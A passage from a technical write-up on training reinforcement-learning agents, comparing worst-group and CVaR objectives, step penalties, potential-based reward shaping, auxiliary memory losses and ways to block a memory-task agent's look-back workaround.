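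| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training example correctly in every group, so the worst-group objective had almost no training loss left to reduce, even though the networks still failed on new examples. Worst-group training worked well only with strong regularisation, which prevents a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Stopping training early does this, as does a large penalty on weight size, though the penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with standard training.

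The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning if the agent trains on a fixed list of levels. Once it has solved all of them, a worst-case objective has nothing left to improve, even if the agent fails on new levels.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights that gave every group an equal share of training. With the settings tuned for each method, the fixed weights reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for the adaptive weights. On MultiNLI they reached 64.8%, compared with 77.7%, and did slightly worse than training on the average loss.

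### Lower means and unsolvable states

Worst-case training has to lower the mean only when no single policy is best from every starting state. In MiniGrid Memory such a policy exists, and it maximises the mean, CVaR and the worst case together. A hopper policy that can't observe the hopper's mass may have to compromise between masses. In the 60/40 T-maze without a cue, worst-case training would make an agent that always turns left choose each direction half the time, which lowers the mean without teaching the agent anything.

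A trainer can limit the loss by optimising the mean and CVaR together, as *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) does. If the objective is half J and half CVaR at the 10% level, a state in the worst tenth has 5.5 times its normal weight, and every other state has half. Tamar and colleagues mention another option, which is to maximise the mean subject to a minimum CVaR.

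Unsolvable starting states are a more serious problem. If one of 64 states is unsolvable, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy and gives no gradient. CVaR at the 10% level still works, although the unsolvable state gets 16% of the weight. If a tenth of all states were unsolvable, this CVaR would also be 0 for every policy. As in evaluation, using shortfalls instead of returns avoids the problem if the best possible values are known.

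### Making the look back expensive

CVaR does little to correct MemoryDT's look back. At α = 1/4, it would give the starting state where the agent looks back four times its normal weight, but only if that state had the lowest value. If the agent also turned the wrong way 1% of the time from another starting state, that state would receive all the weight instead, because the agent would lose 0.0098 there and loses only 0.0073 by looking back.

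A larger penalty per step increases the reward the agent loses by taking a longer route. With a limit of 25 steps, the agent earns 1 − 0.9 × 6/25 = 0.784 for six steps and 0.712 for eight, so the gap grows almost tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.072. In the two-option example, the agent would learn the direct route almost ten times faster. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, it would end up choosing that route 99.9% of the time instead of 68%.

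The shorter limit also gives an untrained agent much less time to reach an object by chance, so it is safer to start with 245 steps and shorten the limit once the agent succeeds. The trainer could instead keep the long limit and deduct 0.036 per step from the reward for success. But a success after 28 steps would then earn a negative reward, while reaching the wrong object earns zero. A slow agent would therefore get more reward by reaching the wrong object, unless the trainer sets a positive minimum reward for success.

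If the penalty per step is too large, the agent may stop gathering information. Suppose it has forgotten the cue and the penalty is c per step. It earns 1 − 8c by looking back and 0.5(1 − 6c) on average by guessing, so guessing earns more when c is above 0.1. This corresponds to a limit of fewer than nine steps. A penalty that large could turn a harmless detour into failure in half of the episodes from that state. The threshold for c is lower in tasks where the agent must search longer for the cue.

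Extra rewards can create workarounds too. If the agent gets a bonus whenever it sees the cue, it may stand and look at it. To prevent this, the trainer can give each state a rating, set to zero at the end of the episode, and add the change in rating to the agent's reward at every step. Without discounting, these additions sum to the same total for every route from a given start, so the agent can't exploit them. For the same reason, they don't widen the gap in total reward between six-step and eight-step routes, though they may help the agent find the object sooner.

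Lowering the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 has about the same effect on the final choice between the two routes as shortening the limit to 25, because only the ratio of the gain to the coefficient matters. The entropy bonus helps while the direct route is still improbable, so the trainer should shrink it gradually. The number of steps the agent takes from each starting state is a better guide to when to shrink it than a fixed schedule.

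None of these changes would affect MemoryDT directly, because it learned from recordings of a PPO agent. To change what it learns, the trainer would have to retrain the PPO agent and record new episodes, or remove the recorded episodes that contain a look back.

### Blocking the workaround and training the memory

Hiding the cue as soon as the agent leaves its starting square makes looking back useless. An agent that hasn't stored the cue then has to guess, which earns 0.489 on average with the 245-step limit. Remembering the cue now adds another 0.489 instead of 0.0073, although the reward rule is the same. However, the trainer can block only workarounds that somebody has noticed. An agent that relied on looking back also returns to chance performance, where storing the cue adds little reward unless the agent also uses it, and trying to use it adds little unless the agent has stored it.

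An auxiliary loss can help with the storing. The trainer adds an output to the network that predicts the cue from the agent's memory at every step, and includes a small multiple of

L = −log q(cue | memory)

in the quantity that training minimises, where q is the probability the output gives to the correct cue. The memory then receives a learning signal that doesn't depend on reward. In the one-bit T-maze model, raising w, which measures how reliably the memory holds the cue, from 0.1 to 1 makes the gradient for using the memory ten times as large. The simulator supplies the correct cue, and the trainer can remove the extra output afterwards.

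This loss teaches the agent only to store the cue. MemoryDT appears to store the cue already but combine it wrongly with the arrangement of the objects, so the correct turn would be a better target for it. The loss also makes a later probe less informative, because training has put the cue in the memory whether or not the policy uses it. Swapping memories between episodes still tests whether the policy uses the cue.

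### Choosing a remedy

The gradient in the two-option example, μ · p(1 − p) · Δ, helps match the remedy to the diagnosed problem. More practice from a starting state or the use of CVaR raises that state's weight μ, demonstrations raise the probability p of the right action, and a higher step cost or a blocked workaround raises the gain Δ.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The agent sometimes succeeds from a known, rare state | More practice from that state |
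| The agent fails from many states that are hard to list | CVaR over starting states, after ordinary training |
| The agent never succeeds from a solvable state | Demonstrations or starts closer to the goal |
| The agent succeeds everywhere but wastes steps in some states | A higher step cost or a smaller entropy bonus |
| The agent uses a workaround in every state | Blocking the workaround |
| The agent does not store the cue | An auxiliary loss for recalling the cue |
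| The agent stores the cue but turns the wrong way | Demonstrations of the correct turn, or an auxiliary loss for predicting it |

Reweighting does not help when a workaround reduces reward by the same amount in every starting state, because no state is worse than the others. More practice does little to fix the look back. Starting every training episode in the state where it occurs would raise that state's weight only fourfold, and the agent would get no practice in the other three.

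After any of these changes, the evaluator should test the agent on the original task. An agent that looks back in one of the four states has a mean return of 0.976 with a 245-step limit and 0.766 with a 25-step limit, although it behaves identically in both.
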